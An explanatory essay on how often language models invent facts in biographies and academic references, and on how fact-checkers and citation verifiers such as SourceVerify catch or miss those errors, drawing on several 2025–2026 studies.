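ChatGPT's precision in 2023 was 80 percent for the most famous people and 16 percent for the most obscure. A reader who checks three claims therefore has a 49 percent chance of finding an error in a celebrity's biography (1 − 0.8³) and a more than 99 percent chance in an obscure person's (1 − 0.16³). The reader would have to check 14 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error in the celebrity's biography. If only 3.7 percent of claims are false, the lowest rate without web access in OpenAI's charts for GPT-5, checking three claims gives the reader about an 11 percent chance of finding an error.

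The formula assumes independent draws, each with the same chance of turning up a true claim. A reader wouldn't check the same claim twice, but the difference is small. If 7 of 35 claims are false, checking three different ones gives a 50 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, while the formula gives 49 percent.

Other departures from the assumption matter more. An average precision of 80 percent could come from four flawless biographies for every completely invented one, and a reader would then find an error in only 20 percent of the biographies. Any variation in precision between biographies lowers the chance of finding an error below 49 percent. Readers also don't pick claims at random, and those who check the opening claims will find fewer errors because precision falls towards the end of a biography. Citations don't help readers choose which claims to check. In answers from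 Perplexity AI, which searches the web, Min and colleagues found citations on 36 percent of supported sentences and 37.6 percent of unsupported ones.

The arithmetic also counts errors that the reader meets, whether or not a source exposes them. If r is the chance that checking a false claim turns up a contradiction, the chance of exposing at least one error is

1 − [1 − (1 − p)r]ᵏ

Suppose r is 90 percent for celebrities and 20 percent for obscure people (both values are hypothetical). Three checks then expose an error 45 percent of the time for the celebrity and 42 percent of the time for the obscure person. Spot checks catch invented biographies far more easily only if the reader treats a failed search as a warning.

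### Finding the evidence

Obama's Wikipedia page can refute the claim that he was born in Chicago, but it also mentions Chicago many times. A passage about his daughters' births there can contain "Obama", "born" and "Chicago" without supporting the claim. A checker that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim may put such a passage first.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces evidence through a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model. The checker searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages for evidence on 128 claims that Wikipedia could settle. For 25 of the claims, it found the evidence when it searched by both shared words and meaning, but missed it when it searched by shared words alone.

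Checking claims against the wrong passages can be less accurate than checking them without any. Usmanova and colleagues found that language models judged a set of social-media claims about climate less accurately with retrieved passages than without them. When they replaced retrieved passages with ones that human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. Their claims were about science, climate and politics, so the figures may differ for biographies. Nahar and colleagues found that search results don't fully protect people either.

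For Brenda Johnston, the search may find nothing. This is the easier case for a checker that is supposed to withhold judgement when evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a checker on 65 claims that annotators had labelled as having too little evidence on Wikipedia. When they gave it a small collection of passages, it handled 49 of the 65 correctly, including 38 of the 39 claims for which the collection had nothing on the subject. When they gave it the whole of Wikipedia, with full pages on the subjects, it got only 14 right, and 48 of its 51 errors were firm verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

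A checker like this might correctly give no verdict on any claim about Johnston, but wrongly confirm an invented detail about a celebrity because the celebrity's page is full of related material. However, the researchers didn't examine whether the text justified the extra verdicts, and some of the 20 million passages may settle claims the annotators thought were open. The checker also used a fairly small model.

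### Contradicted or merely unmentioned

Whether a page can refute a claim depends on the attribute. A person has only one birthplace, so a page that says Honolulu refutes a claim that says Chicago. But a person can have many employers, films or papers, so a page doesn't refute a claim about one of them just by omitting it.

Min and colleagues saw both situations when they sorted 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI's biographies. (These are not the 30 ChatGPT claims for which they searched the web.)

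| Problem with the claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on Wikipedia contradicts a number, date or name | 33.3% | Eric Hacker as baseball's "Pitcher of the Year", when he was Pitcher of the Week |
| One sentence contradicts it, but not word for word | 10.0% | A "successful" film that Wikipedia calls a commercial failure |
| The problem appears only after reading the whole page | 23.3% | The actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* |
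| The claim is subjective | 16.7% | A journalist's praise, copied as if it were fact |
| Other, including annotators' mistakes | 16.7% | A remark that little is known about the person |

The award attributed to Hacker and the film attributed to Faye are each plausible for that person. One sentence in the source is enough to refute the award. To reject the film, a checker has to read both Faye's page and the film's page and notice that neither mentions the other. Min and colleagues call this a page-level contradiction, although both pages only omit the claim. The omission is evidence against it because Wikipedia would probably list an actress's notable role in a famous film.

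Failing to find a source is weaker evidence against a claim when nobody would have written the fact down. No encyclopedia would record where Brenda Johnston trained as a nurse, so finding nothing is little evidence that a claim about her training is false. A missing source can still expose an invention about a private person if the event is serious enough. Newspapers would have covered the murder of two children in Norway, so noyb's failure to find any report was strong evidence against ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

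Much therefore depends on whether a checker flags only the claims that a source refutes or every claim that no source supports.

| Claim | What the sources contain | Flag if refuted | Flag unless supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Chicago | His birthplace, Honolulu | Caught | Caught |
| Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* | Her page, without the film | Probably missed | Caught |
| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland (false) | Nothing about her | Missed | Caught |
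| Brenda Johnston is a nurse (suppose this is true) | Nothing about her | Correctly passed | False alarm |

In principle, the stricter rule catches both kinds of error. But it also rejects true facts about people whose lives nobody has documented, so it can't distinguish an invented biography of an unknown person from an accurate one.

### Reading the evidence correctly

A checker can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right passage. With the small collections, the checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the sources settled, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these 33 cases, the model's verdict was too cautious. For example, one passage described a film as science fiction, but the model did not conclude that the film wasn't horror. In the other 18, automatic safeguards overrode the model's verdict. Some of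 the overridden verdicts were already muddled. For one claim, the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported".

A checker that is too cautious about judging facts incompatible would be especially likely to miss plausible errors. To catch a wrong birthplace, for example, it would have to infer that someone born in Honolulu was not born in Chicago, which most people would hardly notice is an inference.

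In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in a long report on 25 topics and gave eight models each claim along with the web page it cited. The models rejected nearly 100 percent of claims that said the opposite of the truth and about 86 percent of the subtlest errors, which included crediting the wrong person and mixing true and false details. A model with the right source therefore catches most near misses, though they are somewhat harder to detect.

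The larger problem was false alarms. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the claims that the source supported. In a celebrity's biography with 28 true claims and 7 false ones, a checker with these error rates would flag about 6 of the false claims and 5 to 13 of the true ones. The rates come from a single document, and two of the eight models also helped produce the reference answers, which a person then reviewed.

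A model judges claims much less accurately without a source. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether claims in its own biographies were true, its answers implied a precision of 90 percent, compared with 58 percent according to human annotators. When they gave it Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 65 percent, though most of its mistakes were still accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

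### Real papers with the wrong authors

Publications are a good test of source checking because public databases list their titles and authors. A search for the title that Claude attributed to Karpathy finds a real paper, so the checker must also compare the authors to find the error. If the title is invented, the search finds no match, however well the title suits the researcher. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that made-up references often combine real author names with fictitious titles, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

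*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of error from an extended analysis of the 100 computer science references that GPT-4.1 produced in the earlier bibliographic study. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with wrong details and 17 matched no known paper. GPT-4.1 cited the real paper "Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive", for example, but listed five people who hadn't written it as its authors.

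It also credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced generative adversarial networks, with a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". They never wrote a paper with that title, but the title closely resembles two of their real ones. Niimi counted it as a garbled version of a real paper, but a checker that requires an exact title would call it invented, and one that tolerates differences might accept it.

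The largest of these studies is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and had 26 models supply it without searching the web. They searched four databases for each title the models gave, then checked whether the reference included an identifier, a code that should lead to that paper.

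| Result | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| No paper with that title | 55.4% |
| Real title, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Real title and identifier, but a wrong author, journal or year | 16.0% |
| Everything correct | 14.9% |
| The model declined | 1.7% |

A title search alone would accept 42.9 percent of the responses, but only about a third of those were entirely correct. Also requiring a working identifier would raise the correct share to just under half.

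Nearly all of the remaining errors concerned people. Among references with a real title and identifier, the journal was right in 97.1 percent and the year in 95.8 percent, but the author list was right in only 51.7 percent. The model typically named the correct first author and invented the others, so someone who searched for the title and first author would still miss the error. A test based on titles would make Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look about equally reliable, because they gave a real title and identifier in 77.6 and 76.6 percent of responses. But Opus had the authors right in 78.7 percent of these references, and Sonnet in only 28.7 percent.

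These figures show how much a title search can miss. They don't measure how often models credit a well-known researcher with someone else's work, as in the error about Karpathy, because the models had to find a paper that suited a passage rather than one by a particular person.

The five models released in 2026 did better: 35.3 percent of their responses were invented and 31.8 percent were entirely correct. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in only 10.2 percent of responses, partly because it declined 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 percent were invented.

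### References on familiar and unfamiliar topics

If language models make the same kinds of errors about references as about people, invented references should make up a larger share of the errors on obscure topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reviews of research on three mental disorders. Depression is the best known of the three, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, is the least known.

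| GPT-4o's references | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4 (6%) | 17 (28%) | 14 (29%) |
| Real, with an error | 23 (34%) | 17 (28%) | 24 (50%) |
| Completely correct | 41 (60%) | 26 (43%) | 10 (21%) |
| Invented share of all faulty references | 15% | 50% | 37% |

The best-known topic had the fewest faulty references, and most of those were real papers with a wrong detail, which matches the pattern for famous people. But the invented share was higher for binge eating disorder than for the least-known topic, so it didn't rise steadily as topics became more obscure. The narrowness of the request also mattered. GPT-4o invented 46 percent of its references in a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, compared with 17 percent in a general overview.

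These shares are rough because there were only 176 references in total. The researchers counted a reference as real only if both the title and the authors closely matched a publication, so a real title with entirely wrong authors could count as invented. Topaz and colleagues judged references by title, so the two studies' rates of invention and of author errors are not directly comparable.

A much larger test supports the link with familiarity. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues collected 8,913 references from 38 models on 24 topics. All but one of the models did better on topics with more published research. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications. The score combines accuracy with relevance to the topic, so it doesn't separate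 inventions from wrong details.

### Checking each attribute against a record

The most direct remedy for a wrong author is to check every field separately. Smith and colleagues did this with a service called SourceVerify, which looks up a reference in several databases and compares the title, authors, year, publication and identifier one by one. Each field scores 1 if it matches, −1 if the record contradicts it and 0 if the service can't tell, with partial credit for near matches. The overall score is a weighted average of the fields present:

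score = Σ (weight × field score) / Σ weights

Title and identifier have weights of 0.25 each, authors 0.20, and year and publication 0.15 each. A real paper with entirely wrong authors and no other mistake therefore scores

0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.60

An invented paper scores 0 if the service can't confirm any of its fields. The average score can separate invented papers from real ones, but it makes a real paper with the wrong authors look mostly right. That error is visible only in the result for the author field.

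When people rated 288 of the references, SourceVerify's results matched 94.4 percent of their ratings on whether a paper was real, and it never confirmed an invented one. All 17 mismatches involved real papers that it failed to confirm, and each of those references contained a mistake. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four carried out this comparison without him.

*CiteAnchor* (2026), which describes another checker, reports that databases combining records from many sources often have incomplete author lists. Its checker therefore doesn't count an author mismatch as a conflict unless more reliable evidence supports it. This avoids false accusations but may let some wrongly credited papers through. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five citation checkers and found them useful as early warnings, though gaps in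 the databases and inconsistent results limited all of them.

Even so, looking up a reference works much better than asking a model whether it is valid. In *GhostCite* (2026), 12 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Their accuracy ranged from 32 to 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The most accurate model correctly labeled all 50 invalid references but only 6 of the 50 valid ones.

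Checking that a link works is a weaker test. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three models a tool that tests web links, and the share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent. But a working link can lead to the wrong page. Linardon and colleagues found that 64 percent of the identifiers GPT-4o supplied for invented references led to real articles on unrelated topics.

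### Asking separate questions

Another remedy is to turn each claim into a question and answer it without looking at the draft. The question "Where was Obama born?" allows the answer "Honolulu", whereas a checker that starts from "Obama was born in Chicago" may search for passages about Chicago.

Turning claims into questions before checking them has given disappointing results so far. Min and colleagues found that generating a question from each claim and comparing the answer with the claim worked less well than judging the claim directly, because they had little control over the questions. A question such as "Which president was born in Chicago?" would repeat the claim's error. Pavlíček and colleagues had their checker write up to three questions about each claim and search for each one. In their most controlled run on the full collections, this corrected 21 verdicts but made 19 correct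 ones wrong, and it took more than four times as many calls to the model.

Neither experiment had a model answer questions about biographies it had written itself. In that case, a separate question might help for a different reason, because rewording sometimes helps a model recall a fact it has stored but missed the first time. This could correct an error about Obama's birthplace. For Brenda Johnston, the model would only guess again, though a different guess would be a warning.

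### Starting from the record

Topaz and colleagues suggest giving the model a paper's full database record so that it doesn't have to complete the author list from memory. The same could work for biographies of well-known people. Wikidata stores a person's place of birth separately from places of residence and work, so a system that copied the birthplace from Wikidata would be much less likely to confuse Honolulu with Chicago. The birthplace could still be wrong if Wikidata had an error or the system chose the wrong person of that name.

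No such record exists for most private individuals, so a system that printed only sourced claims would have to omit Brenda Johnston's biography entirely, including any details that happened to be true.
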